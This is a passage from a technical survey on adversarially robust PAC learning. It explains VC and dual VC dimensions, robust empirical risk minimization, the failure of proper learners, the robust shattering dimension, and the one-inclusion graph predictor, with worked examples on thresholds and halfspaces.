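# Which hypothesis classes can be learned robustly: combinatorial characterizations of adversarially robust PAC learnability

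## The robust learning problem and what would count as a characterization

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Noise too faint for a person to notice can change the label that an image classifier gives a photograph, and small stickers on a traffic sign can make a self-driving car's vision system misread it. A classifier is adversarially robust if it still gives the correct label after any alteration in a specified set. Adversarially robust learning is the problem of finding such a classifier from random labelled examples. The theory concerns when this is possible and how many examples it takes. Both questions have had good answers for decades in the older theory of learning without an adversary, which is also the source of most of the robust theory's vocabulary.

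### Learning without an adversary

Leslie Valiant introduced the older theory, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in 1984. A learner is any procedure that turns data into a classifier. It receives m independent random pairs (x, y) from an unknown probability distribution D, where x is an input and y is its label, +1 or −1. It must return a classifier whose error, the probability of mislabelling a fresh pair from D, is at most ε. Since the sample may be unrepresentative, the learner may fail with probability up to δ.

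No learner can do this for every conceivable labelling rule, so the theory fixes a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers that serves as the benchmark. In the realizable case, some member of H has zero error. The agnostic case drops that assumption, and the learner must come within ε of the best error any member of H achieves. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples m with which some learner succeeds on every allowed distribution, regardless of computing time.

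In the class of thresholds on a line, for example, inputs are real numbers, and the hypothesis with cut a labels x as +1 if x < a and −1 otherwise. In the realizable case there is a true cut, and the learner can pick any cut that agrees with the sample. Its error exceeds ε only if no example fell in the stretch of probability ε just to the left of the true cut, or in the one just to the right. All m draws miss a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 37 examples. There are infinitely many thresholds, so the number of hypotheses evidently doesn't determine how hard a class is to learn.

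The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of H measures how freely H can label finite sets of points. H *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of assigning +1 and −1 to them, some hypothesis in H produces exactly that assignment. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily large sets. Thresholds have d = 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold gives −1 to the left point and +1 to the right one. Intervals, which give +1 inside and −1 outside, have d = 2. They shatter any pair but no set of three, because an interval that contains the outer two points also contains the middle one.

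If d is infinite, H is not learnable. Suppose H shatters 2m points and D is uniform over them. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of the points unseen, and every labelling of the unseen points agrees with some hypothesis in H. The learner can only guess on those points, so for some labelling its average error is at least 1/4. When d is infinite, H shatters 2m points for every m, so this bound holds at every sample size.

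The converse also holds, and the two together form the fundamental theorem of statistical learning: a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Up to constant factors, the sample complexity is (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case, or d/ε and d/ε² for short. (The square arises as it does in coin tossing, where telling a fair coin from one with bias ε takes about 1/ε² tosses.) Empirical risk minimization, which chooses a hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample, achieves the agnostic rate, and achieves the realizable rate up to a logarithmic factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, credit Hanneke (2016) with the first learner to remove that factor.

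### Moving the test point

Robust learning differs from standard PAC learning only in that, at test time, an adversary replaces x with some z from a perturbation set U(x), and the classifier must still output the label of x. For images, U(x) is often the set of all images that differ from x by at most some small amount in every pixel. But the theory allows U to be any map from inputs to non-empty sets of inputs, so U(x) need not be small, have any geometric structure, or even contain x. The learner knows U unless stated otherwise.

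The error of the older theory gives way to the *robust risk*:

R_U(h; D) = the probability, over a random pair (x, y) from D, that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y.

If h misclassifies even one z in U(x), it counts as wrong on the whole example. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) defines robust PAC learning in terms of robust risk. H is robustly learnable with respect to U in the realizable case if, for every ε and δ, some finite number of examples lets a learner reach robust risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, on every distribution for which a member of H has robust risk zero. In the agnostic case, the distribution is arbitrary and the learner must come within ε of the smallest robust risk in H. The smallest sufficient number of examples is again the sample complexity, which now depends on the pair (H, U). If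 U(x) contains only x itself, these definitions reduce to ordinary PAC learning.

The adversary acts only at test time. The training sample consists of unaltered labeled examples drawn from D. Learning from a tampered sample is a different problem, usually studied under the name data poisoning.

Thresholds show how robust risk can differ from ordinary risk. Suppose x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the true cut is at 0.5, and the adversary can move any point by up to 0.05. The threshold at 0.5 has zero ordinary error, but its robust risk is 0.1 because the adversary can push every point between 0.45 and 0.55 across the cut. Shifting the cut a little leaves the robust risk at 0.1, and shifting it further increases the risk. So a distribution that is realizable in the ordinary sense need not be robustly realizable. No classifier outside the class can achieve zero robust risk either.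 For example, the points 0.48 and 0.52 have different labels, but the adversary can move both to 0.5, where a classifier can give only one label. If D put no probability within 0.05 of the cut, the threshold at 0.5 would have zero robust risk.

Definitions in the literature differ slightly. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, measure a learner by its expected robust risk over random samples, so the sample complexity depends on ε but not δ. The two conventions agree on which classes are learnable. By Markov's inequality, an expected risk of εδ implies a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

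All of these definitions take the worst case over distributions, so a gap between ordinary and robust learning on one family of distributions does not imply a gap in the worst case. Montasser and colleagues discuss a 2018 result for data drawn from a mixture of two spherical Gaussians in n dimensions, where a constant number of examples suffices for ordinary learning but robust learning needs at least on the order of √n/log n. On some other distribution, ordinary learning may already be as hard as robust learning is in the worst case.

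### RERM, proper learners and improper ones

The obvious way to learn robustly is to copy empirical risk minimization. Robust empirical risk minimization, or RERM, picks a hypothesis h in H that minimizes

(1/m) × the number of training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) for which some z in U(xᵢ) has h(z) ≠ yᵢ.

Theorists treat RERM as the formal counterpart of adversarial training, the practice of fitting a neural network to perturbed versions of its training data. The usual argument for RERM is that, with enough data, robust risk on the sample should be close to true robust risk for every hypothesis in H. This argument works when every U(x) has at most k elements, with d log k in place of d. Montasser (2023) shows this in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* by replacing each training point with its possible perturbations, of which there are at most k, and counting the labellings of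 the enlarged set. This counting gives no bound when U(x) is infinite, as it usually is when U(x) is a ball around x.

RERM is a *proper* learner, one that must output a member of H. An *improper* learner may output any classifier, typically a majority vote over several members of H. Take the three intervals from 0 to 2, from 3 to 5, and from 0 to 5. Their majority vote gives +1 on the first two and −1 on the gap between them, which no single interval does. In ordinary PAC learning, proper learners are enough, since empirical risk minimization is proper and learns every learnable class. In robust learning, however, Montasser and colleagues found in 2019 a class with d = 1 on which RERM and every other proper learner fail.

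### The dual VC dimension

When learners output votes, the number of voters they need matters, and this brings in a second dimension. The dual VC dimension d* reverses the roles of points and hypotheses in the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of hypotheses that the points shatter, meaning that for every assignment of +1 and −1 to those hypotheses, some point receives exactly those labels from them.

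A class of three hypotheses on eight points shows that d and d* can differ:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| h₂ | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| h₃ | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |

Shattering two points requires at least four hypotheses, one for each labelling, and there are only three. A single point such as x₂ receives both labels, so d = 1. The columns include all eight possible patterns of labels on the three hypotheses, so d* = 3.

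The gap cannot be larger than this when d = 1. In general d* is less than 2^(d+1), a bound due to Patrick Assouad. To see why, suppose the points shattered 2^(d+1) hypotheses, and give each hypothesis a different string of d + 1 bits. For each bit position, some point receives +1 from exactly the hypotheses with a 1 in that position. Those d + 1 points then receive every possible labelling, which contradicts the definition of d. The construction in the table, with 2^(d+1) − 1 hypotheses and all possible columns, attains the bound for every d.

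The dual dimension d* can be exponentially larger than d, but for many familiar classes it is not. Thresholds have d* = 1. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, notes that d* = d for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary, and that d* is at most polynomial in d for feed-forward neural networks with threshold activations. For seven years, it was unclear whether the exponential worst case affected the number of examples or only the number of voters.

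### Two questions

Work on robust learnability has pursued two questions that sound alike.

(a) For a given pair (H, U), what quantity is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable with respect to U?

(b) For a given H, how many examples suffice whatever U is?

Question (a) is about one adversary at a time, and any answer has to take account of U, because a strong adversary can make most of H useless as a benchmark and leave only a part that is easy to learn. Montasser and colleagues give two examples. In the first, which is extreme, H contains every possible classifier on an infinite set of inputs, so d is infinite and H is not learnable in the ordinary sense. If U(x) is the whole input space, any classifier that uses both labels is robustly wrong on every example. That leaves only the two constant classifiers, and in the realizable case one training example is enough to choose between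 them. In the second, less artificial example, the inputs have infinitely many coordinates, H consists of the halfspaces through the origin, and the adversary may corrupt everything except the first k coordinates. Again d is infinite, but a learner that discards the corruptible coordinates and fits a halfspace to the other k needs only on the order of k examples.

Question (b) asks for the largest sample complexity that any choice of U can force. The learner knows U and may tailor its classifier to it, but the bound on the number of examples must hold for every U. Since U(x) = {x} is one possible choice, the answer is at least the ordinary PAC sample complexity, and it is infinite when d is infinite. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that a finite d is enough for robust learning under every U, so learnability depends only on whether d is finite, as in ordinary PAC learning. Determining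 how many examples are needed took longer. The 2019 upper bound grows, up to logarithmic factors, with the product of d and d*, which can be exponential in d, while the lower bound is linear in d.

An answer to (b) gives an upper bound for every pair (H, U), but the bound may be far too loose for a particular pair. It gives no finite bound for classes with infinite d, though the two examples above show that such classes can still be easy to learn. Hanneke and Shaeiri, whose paper is about (b), list the optimal sample complexity of a fixed pair as an open problem.

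The VC dimension is the model for what a characterization should deliver. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The dimension also appears in both the upper and lower bounds on sample complexity, which match up to constants or logarithmic factors, and empirical risk minimization attains the upper bound or nearly so. Montasser's 2023 thesis likewise cites tight sample bounds and guidance in designing algorithms as reasons to seek a combinatorial measure. The measure should be combinatorial because the sample complexity at fixed ε and δ is already a number determined by (H, U), and calling it a dimension would explain nothing. A useful dimension is defined in terms of points, labels and perturbation sets, without reference to distributions or learners. Ideally, a finite collection of points is enough to prove that the dimension is large, as a shattered set is for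 the VC dimension. This requirement is formalized as the finite character property.

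## 2019: finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary

### The robust loss class

The usual argument for RERM holds whenever the *robust loss class* has finite VC dimension. For each h in H, this class contains the function that maps a labelled example (x, y) to 1 if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, and to 0 otherwise. The expectation of this function is the robust risk of h, and RERM chooses h to minimize its average over the sample.

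Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, derived a sample bound from this idea. They replace each h with a corrupted version that outputs +1 at x if h gives +1 to all of U(x), −1 if h gives −1 to all of U(x), and otherwise a special symbol that always counts as wrong. The robust risk of h equals the ordinary risk of its corrupted version, so the usual proofs for learning without an adversary apply. If v is the VC dimension of the robust loss class, RERM learns H, even in the agnostic case, from on the order of (v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

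Halfspaces in n dimensions have ordinary VC dimension n + 1, and Cullina and colleagues proved that v is also n + 1 when U(x) is a ball around x in any of the usual norms. A halfspace is robustly correct on (x, y) if x lies on the correct side of the boundary and farther from it than the adversary can reach. With suitable scaling, the signed distance from x to the boundary is a linear function of the halfspace's n + 1 parameters. On n + 2 points, such functions cannot produce every pattern of "far enough" and "not far enough", by much the same linear algebra that shows halfspaces cannot shatter n + 2 points. So RERM learns linear classifiers under norm-bounded attacks about as well as empirical risk minimization learns them without an adversary.

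### A gap of any size

For other classes, v can be much larger than d. In an example from Cullina and colleagues, the inputs are the points of an integer grid, each hypothesis labels a single grid point +1, and the adversary can move every coordinate by 1. This class has d = 1, but v is at least the dimension of the grid. Montasser and colleagues found another example in 2019 and built on it to prove an impossibility result.

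Their construction starts with m points x₁, …, x_m whose perturbation sets do not overlap. H has one hypothesis h_b for each string b of m bits. For every position i where b has a 1, pick a point in U(xᵢ), other than xᵢ, that no other string uses. Then h_b gives −1 to the points picked for b and +1 to everything else. For m = 2, the construction needs two points p and p′ in U(x₁), and two points q and q′ in U(x₂):

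| | p | p′ | q | q′ | Robust mistake on (x₁, +1) | Robust mistake on (x₂, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | + | + | + | + | no | no |
| h₁₀ | − | + | + | + | yes | no |
| h₀₁ | + | + | − | + | no | yes |
| h₁₁ | + | − | + | − | yes | yes |

The last two columns contain every combination of yes and no, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. The same argument holds for any m, because h_b makes a robust mistake on (xᵢ, +1) exactly when the i-th bit of b is 1, so v is at least m.

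But d is only 1, because no point gets −1 from more than one hypothesis. If two points get −1 from the same hypothesis, every hypothesis labels them alike. Otherwise, no hypothesis gives −1 to both. Either way, at least one of the four labellings of the pair is missing. d and v differ because a robust mistake on xᵢ can occur anywhere in U(xᵢ). Many hypotheses make robust mistakes on the same xᵢ without any two being wrong at the same point, and the ordinary VC dimension depends only on labels at individual points.

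Each U(xᵢ) must contain 2^(m−1) spare points for this, so m can be at most about log₂ k if no perturbation set has more than k elements, but it can be arbitrarily large if the perturbation sets are balls in a continuous space.

### Proper learners can fail at every sample size

A large v means only that the usual argument for RERM fails. In the construction above, a proper learner could still succeed by always returning h₀₀…₀, which gives +1 everywhere. Montasser and colleagues therefore removed that hypothesis. They took 3m points and kept only the hypotheses whose strings have exactly m ones. Each of these is robustly right on 2m of the points and wrong on the other m. The distribution is uniform over 2m of the points, all labeled +1, but the learner doesn't know which 2m. Some hypothesis in H has robust risk zero. But after m examples, a proper learner can do no better than guess where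 to put its m mistakes, and for some choice of the 2m points its robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then combined copies of the construction for every m into one class, which still has d = 1 but which no proper learner can robustly learn from any number of examples.

Improper learners can succeed on these distributions. Within one copy of the construction, at most one hypothesis labels any given point −1, so the majority vote of any three different hypotheses labels every point in that copy +1. The vote is therefore robustly correct on every example, even though none of the three hypotheses is robustly correct on all of them.

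The theorem proves that such classes exist, but not that practitioners use them. Experimenters had already noticed that robust error rises more between training and test data than ordinary error does, and a failure of RERM is one possible explanation. But the class in the proof looks nothing like a neural network, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether any network architecture of interest has the same gap between proper and improper learning. The bound of Cullina and colleagues rules out this gap for halfspaces under norm-bounded attacks.

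### A learner for every class of finite VC dimension

The positive result of the 2019 paper is a learner that works for every H with finite d and every U. It outputs a majority vote of hypotheses that RERM produces from small parts of the sample. Montasser and colleagues adapted it from a method that Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff devised for ordinary learning. The description below covers the realizable case, with a sample S of m examples.

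The learner begins by running RERM on every subset of S of size s, where s is a constant multiple of d. This gives a pool of at most (em/s)^s hypotheses. By ordinary PAC learning, s is large enough that, with positive probability over s random examples, every hypothesis in H that labels all of them correctly has ordinary error below 1/3.

The final vote must be right on every perturbation of every example in S, and there may be infinitely many perturbations. To cut them down to a finite number, the learner first gives each perturbation the label of the example it came from. (Two examples with different labels cannot share a perturbation, since some hypothesis in H is robustly right on both.) If the hypotheses in the pool that are wrong on a perturbation z are exactly those that are wrong on another perturbation z′, then any vote among members of the pool is right on both or wrong on both,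 so the learner needs to keep only one of them. This leaves one perturbation for each different pattern of right and wrong answers that the perturbations produce on the pool.

The dual VC dimension d* bounds the number of perturbations left. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label M points in at most on the order of M^d ways. Here the hypotheses act as the points and the perturbations act as the classifiers, so a pool of M hypotheses leaves at most on the order of M^(d*) perturbations. The pool may contain about m^s hypotheses, with s proportional to d, so the number of perturbations left is at most m raised to a power of order d·d*. This number is huge, but the later steps depend only on its logarithm.

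A good vote is possible because, for any weights on the remaining perturbations, some hypothesis in the pool is right on more than 2/3 of the weight. We can show this by drawing s perturbations at random according to the weights. A hypothesis that is robustly right on all of S is right on every perturbation, so this is an ordinary realizable learning problem. By the choice of s, for at least one draw, every hypothesis that is right on the s drawn perturbations has error below 1/3 under the weights. When RERM runs on the examples those perturbations came from, it returns a hypothesis that is right on all of the examples' perturbations, including the ones drawn, and this hypothesis belongs to the pool.

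Boosting uses this property to build a majority vote. In each round, the algorithm picks a hypothesis that does well under the current weights, then shifts weight to the perturbations that this hypothesis gets wrong. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations, and this logarithm is of order d·d*·log(m/d). At the end, at least 5/9 of the chosen hypotheses are correct on each perturbation, so their majority vote is robustly correct on all of S.

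A vote among fewer of the chosen hypotheses is enough. If N of them are drawn at random, with N a constant multiple of d*, the share of correct votes at any one point is probably close to the share among all the chosen hypotheses. A finite dual VC dimension makes this true at all points at once, just as a finite VC dimension makes sample error close to true error for all hypotheses at once. Some draw of N hypotheses therefore changes the share by less than 1/18 at every point. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the correct votes remain a majority on every perturbation.

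We still need to bound the robust risk on new examples. Because v may be infinite, the bound relies on the final classifier's short description rather than on the robust loss class. The classifier is a vote of N hypotheses, and RERM produced each of them from s examples, so q = N·s examples from S determine it completely. This is a sample compression scheme.

To see why a short description helps, fix q positions in the sample and look at the classifier that the examples in those positions determine. It doesn't depend on the other m − q examples. If its robust risk is above ε, the probability that it is robustly right on all the others is below (1 − ε)^(m−q). There are at most m^q ways to choose the positions. Adding up the probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that the scheme can build and that is robustly right on all of S has robust risk at most

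(q ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − q).

This argument is decades old in ordinary learning. It assumes only one thing about the loss, that a classifier is either right or wrong on each example, so it applies unchanged to robust mistakes.

### Where the exponential bound comes from

Since s is of order d and N is of order d*, the description uses on the order of d·d* examples. Solving for m gives a sample complexity of at most order

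(d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

The factor d comes from the number of examples behind each voter, and the factor d* from the number of voters. (Without the shortening of the vote, the description would have used on the order of d²·d*·log(m/d) examples.) As d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, the bound is exponential in d in the worst case. The table shows the product d·d* when d* = d, as for halfspaces, and when d* is as large as it can be:

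| d | d·d* when d* = d | d·d* when d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 315 |
| 10 | 100 | 20,470 |
| 20 | 400 | 41,943,020 |

The 2019 paper gives no evidence that any class needs this many examples. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a new analysis or a new learner could make the bound linear in d. They thought that progress on an old open problem, whether every class has a compression scheme of size proportional to d, might help. Montasser's 2026 proof removed the exponential factor without using compression.

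The learner is also far from practical. It calls RERM on the order of m^d times, and the boosting step takes time and memory of order m^(d·d*). It is valuable as a proof that any class learnable in the ordinary sense is robustly learnable under every U. A reduction in the same paper extends this result to the agnostic case.

Unlike bounds for proper learners, the improper learner's bound depends only on d and d*, not on the size of the perturbation sets. If no U(x) has more than k elements, the construction that defeats proper learners still works with m of about log k, so the number of examples they need sometimes grows at least with log k, even when d = 1. For small k, the improper learner can also skip the pruning step, because the sample has at most mk perturbations in total. Its sample complexity is then about d log k/ε, up to further logarithmic factors, and no longer depends on d*.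 An earlier bound by Idan Attias, Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour grew in proportion to k log k.

### Learnable pairs with infinite VC dimension

For a particular U, finite d is not necessary, as the two earlier examples of learnable pairs with infinite d show.

In the first, H contains every classifier and U(x) is the whole input space. The learner therefore competes only with the two constant classifiers, and one example is enough in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, the learner has to find out which label is more common. Like finding the more likely side of a biased coin, this takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples.

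In the second case, from the 2022 paper by Montasser and colleagues, H consists of halfspaces in infinitely many dimensions and the adversary can corrupt all but k features. If a halfspace gives any weight to a corruptible feature, the adversary can move x to either side by changing that feature enough, so the halfspace is robustly wrong on every example. So the learner only has to consider halfspaces that use just the other k features, and on the order of k examples are enough at a fixed accuracy.

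The VC dimension of the robust loss class, v, gives the right answer in both examples. In the first, the robust loss class has only three members, one for each of the two constant classifiers and one, always equal to 1, for all the rest. Three functions cannot shatter two labeled examples, so v = 1. In the second, v is about k, which fits a formula that Cullina and colleagues proved for halfspaces in n dimensions. If the adversary can move x without limit along j independent directions, and by a bounded amount along the others, then v = n + 1 − j. When j = n − k, v is k + 1 however large n is.

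So finite d and finite v are each sufficient, and neither implies the other. Some learnable pairs have neither. For example, suppose that inputs come in two kinds, and that the adversary can change an input only into another of the same kind. On the first kind, use the class that proper learners cannot robustly learn, which has d = 1 and infinite v. On the second kind, use all classifiers and let U(x) contain every input of that kind, which gives infinite d and v = 1. Let H contain every combination of a classifier from the first class with one from the second. Then d and v are both infinite, but a learner can divide the sample by kind and solve the two problems separately.

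### Shattering whole perturbation sets

A dimension for a given pair (H, U) should ignore H's ability to give a point both labels if it can do so only through hypotheses that are robustly wrong on every nearby example, because this ability does not make learning harder. The simplest way to do this is to require hypotheses to label whole perturbation sets. The dimension is then the largest r for which there are points x₁, …, x_r such that, for every assignment of labels, some hypothesis in H gives the i-th label to all of U(xᵢ) for every i. For halfspaces and Euclidean balls, this is shattering with a margin, and the dimension equals the fat-shattering dimension, an older quantity from the theory of real-valued prediction.

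If this count is infinite, H is not robustly learnable, for the same reason that a class with infinite d is not learnable in the ordinary sense. But the count can be zero for a class that is not robustly learnable. Montasser and colleagues proved this with pairs of balls that touch at a single point. On the line, let U(x) be the interval from x − 1 to x + 1, so that U(0) and U(2) share only the point 1. Let every hypothesis give +1 to the rest of U(0) and −1 to the rest of U(2), and leave the label of the point 1 free. Repeat this around 10 and 12, around 20 and 22, and so on, with +1 everywhere else, and let H contain every combination of the free labels. A hypothesis can then give +1 but not −1 to all of U(0), and −1 but not +1 to all of U(2). No perturbation set gets +1 throughout from one hypothesis and −1 throughout from another, so the count is zero.

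Suppose a coin toss decides whether the distribution contains (0, +1) or (2, −1), and likewise for 10 and 12 and all the other pairs up to some large number. A hypothesis with the right free labels has robust risk zero. But a learner that has seen no example from a pair must still choose a label for the touching point, with no information about which one is right. Because there are infinitely many pairs, no finite sample size is enough for every such distribution.

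The touching points cause the difficulty, although none of them ever appears as an example. Montasser and colleagues built this into their definition. H *robustly shatters* the points z₁, …, z_r if each zᵢ has two originals, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻, that satisfy two conditions:

- zᵢ lies in both U(xᵢ⁺) and U(xᵢ⁻).
- For every assignment of labels to z₁, …, z_r, a single hypothesis in H does the following for all i: it gives +1 to all of U(xᵢ⁺) if the label of zᵢ is +1, and −1 to all of U(xᵢ⁻) if the label is −1.

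The robust shattering dimension, dim_U(H), is the size of the largest set of points that H robustly shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. It is infinite for the touching intervals, where the originals of the point 1 are 0 and 2. The simpler count is the special case in which both originals of zᵢ are zᵢ itself. To robustly shatter z₁, …, z_r, H must give them every possible labelling, so dim_U(H) is at most d, with equality when U(x) = {x}.

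### Why the robust shattering dimension is a lower bound

Suppose H robustly shatters z₁, …, z_r. A separate fair coin toss determines each label yᵢ, and the i-th example is (xᵢ⁺, +1) or (xᵢ⁻, −1) accordingly. The distribution gives probability 1 − 8ε to the first example and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other r − 1 "rare" examples. By robust shattering, some hypothesis in H is robustly correct on all r examples, so the distribution is realizable.

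A learner given m = (r − 1)/(32ε) examples draws rare examples (r − 1)/4 times on average, so by Markov's inequality it does so at most (r − 1)/2 times with probability at least 1/2. In that case, at least half of the rare examples remain unseen. If the i-th rare example is unseen, the sample carries no information about yᵢ, but the learner's classifier still gives zᵢ a single label. The adversary can reach zᵢ from either original, so the classifier is robustly wrong on the i-th example with probability at least 1/2.

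The unseen rare examples have a total probability of at least 4ε and contribute at least 2ε to the expected robust risk. All rare examples together contribute at most 8ε. If their contribution reaches ε with probability p, its expectation is at most 8εp + ε(1 − p). This expectation is at least 2ε, so p is at least 1/7. Multiplying by the earlier probability of 1/2 shows that, for some outcome of the coin tosses, the learner has robust risk at least ε with probability at least 1/14. To keep that probability below 1/14, a learner needs more than (r − 1)/(32ε) examples.

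The sample complexity in the realizable case is therefore at least of order dim_U(H)/ε. Montasser and colleagues add a term log(1/δ)/ε by separately considering one rare example that the learner may never see. In the agnostic case, they give both originals of each zᵢ positive probability, with a slight bias towards one of them. The learner must detect the direction of every bias, which raises the bound to dim_U(H)/ε².

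The pairs discussed so far show how the three quantities compare:

| H and U | d | v | dim_U(H) | Robustly learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces in n dimensions, norm balls | n + 1 | n + 1 | n + 1 | yes |
| The class that defeats proper learners | 1 | ∞ | 0 | yes, but only improperly |
| All classifiers, U(x) = all inputs | ∞ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Halfspaces, all but k features corruptible | ∞ | about k | k | yes |
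| Two kinds of input, combining rows 2 and 3 | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | yes |
| Touching intervals | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | no |
| All classifiers on an infinite set, U(x) = {x} | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | no |

The entry in the second row is zero because no hypothesis in that class labels an entire ball −1. Every robustly realizable distribution therefore has only +1 labels, so a learner can succeed without any data by outputting the constant classifier +1, which is not in the class.

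In each row, dim_U(H) is finite exactly when the pair is learnable, so it was a plausible candidate for the dimension that decides robust learnability. The 2019 results don't settle whether it is. For every pair (H, U) they place the realizable sample complexity, leaving out δ, between

order dim_U(H)/ε and 2^(O(d)) · (1/ε) log(1/ε).

The upper bound can be infinite when a single example is enough, as in the third row. The lower bound might be just as loose, because Montasser and colleagues had not proved that every class with finite dim_U(H) is learnable. In their 2022 paper, they conjectured that finite dim_U(H) is not sufficient, and that dim_U(H) can stay below a fixed constant while the number of examples needed grows without limit.

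## From the one-inclusion graph of 1994 to a graph of all data sets in 2022

In the 2022 paper with this conjecture, Montasser and colleagues start their characterization from a learner, the one-inclusion graph predictor, rather than from another kind of shattered set. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), in *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, devised this predictor for learning without an adversary. Its error bound doesn't rely on uniform convergence, which can fail for robust risk, and its output need not belong to H. But the bound assumes that the test point is drawn at random, and an adversary violates that assumption.

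### The graph of labellings

In the 1994 setting, the learner receives n random points and the labels of n − 1 of them, and has to predict the missing label. For n fixed points, the vertices of the one-inclusion graph are the labellings that H produces on these points, and an edge joins two labellings if they differ at exactly one point.

Suppose the learner knows every label except that of xᵢ. If only one vertex agrees with the known labels, the learner predicts that vertex's label for xᵢ. If two vertices agree with them, they differ only at xᵢ, so an edge joins them and the learner must choose between its two ends. An *orientation* of the graph makes all these choices by directing each edge towards one of its ends, and the learner predicts the label of xᵢ at that end. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a game in which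 the learner sees a random edge at a hidden vertex and has to guess the vertex.

Thresholds produce four labellings of three points x₁ < x₂ < x₃, and their graph is a path:

−−− → +−− → ++− → +++

The edges belong to x₁, x₂ and x₃, in that order. The arrows show one possible orientation, which amounts to predicting +1 whenever the known labels leave both answers open. The table lists its prediction for each point when the other two labels are known:

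| Correct labelling | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Mistakes | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −−− | + (wrong) | − | − | 1 | 1 |
| +−− | + | + (wrong) | − | 1 | 1 |
| ++− | + | + | + (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| +++ | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree for every class and every orientation. If the correct labelling is v, the learner is wrong about xᵢ exactly when v has an edge at xᵢ that points away from v. So the number of mistakes, over all choices of the hidden point, is the *out-degree* of v, the number of edges that leave it. No orientation of the path makes every out-degree zero, because each edge leaves one of its ends. Some orientations are worse than the one shown. If both edges at +−− point away from it, the learner makes two mistakes when +−− is correct.

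Now suppose all n examples are drawn independently from D. The learner trains on the first n − 1 and predicts the label of the last. Independent draws are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, so the probability of a mistake is the same if the test example is instead chosen at random from the n. For any given n examples, that probability is the out-degree of the correct labelling divided by n. The expected error after n − 1 training examples is therefore at most the largest out-degree divided by n. For thresholds, 99 training examples give an expected error of at most 1%.

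### Why d outgoing edges are enough

Haussler and colleagues proved that if H has VC dimension d, the graph has an orientation in which no out-degree exceeds d. This makes the expected error at most d/n.

The proof depends on the graph having at most d times as many edges as vertices. One way to show this is shifting, a technique David Haussler applied to these graphs in 1995. Shifting goes through the points one at a time and, at each point, changes +1 to −1 in every labelling for which the result is not already in the set. This is repeated until nothing changes. Each step leaves the number of labellings unchanged and, as Brukhim and colleagues recount, never lowers the number of edges or raises the VC dimension. For thresholds on three points, the final set is −−−, +−−, −+− and −−+, which still has three edges.

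In the final set, changing any +1 in a labelling to −1 gives another labelling in the set. If a labelling has k plus signs, the set therefore contains all 2^k labellings of those k points, so it shatters them and k is at most d. Each edge joins two labellings that differ at one point. If we assign each edge to the labelling with more plus signs, no labelling gets more than d edges.

The same bound holds for any subset of the original labellings, since a subset cannot have a larger VC dimension. By Hall's marriage theorem, we can then assign each edge to one of its ends so that no vertex receives more than d edges. Directing each edge away from its assigned end gives the orientation.

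Li, Long and Srinivasan (2001) showed in *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* that the 1994 bound on average error is within a factor 1 + o(1) of the best possible. But the algorithm can miss the optimal rate when the error has to be small with high probability, according to *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022).

### What goes wrong when an adversary chooses the test point

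In robust learning, the learner has to label some z in U(x) without seeing x. It could still build the graph on the training points and z, but the error bound would no longer apply, because z is not exchangeable with the training points.

Thresholds show how large the robust risk can remain while the ordinary error goes to zero. In the earlier example, the cut is at 0.5 and the adversary can move any input by up to 0.05. Let D be uniform over the inputs from 0 to 1 that are at least 0.05 from the cut, which makes the problem robustly realizable. The orientation in the table predicts +1 whenever both labels are possible, so the resulting classifier switches to −1 at the leftmost negative training example. With more data this example gets closer to 0.55, and the ordinary error falls at the rate 1/n. But if a negative input is within 0.05 to the right of this example, the adversary can move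 it to the left of the example, where the classifier outputs +1. Negative inputs already to the left of the example are misclassified without any perturbation. Together, these two groups have probability at least 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%, so the robust risk stays above 5% however large the sample is. Most of the perturbed inputs that cause the mistakes lie between 0.5 and 0.55, where no training example ever falls.

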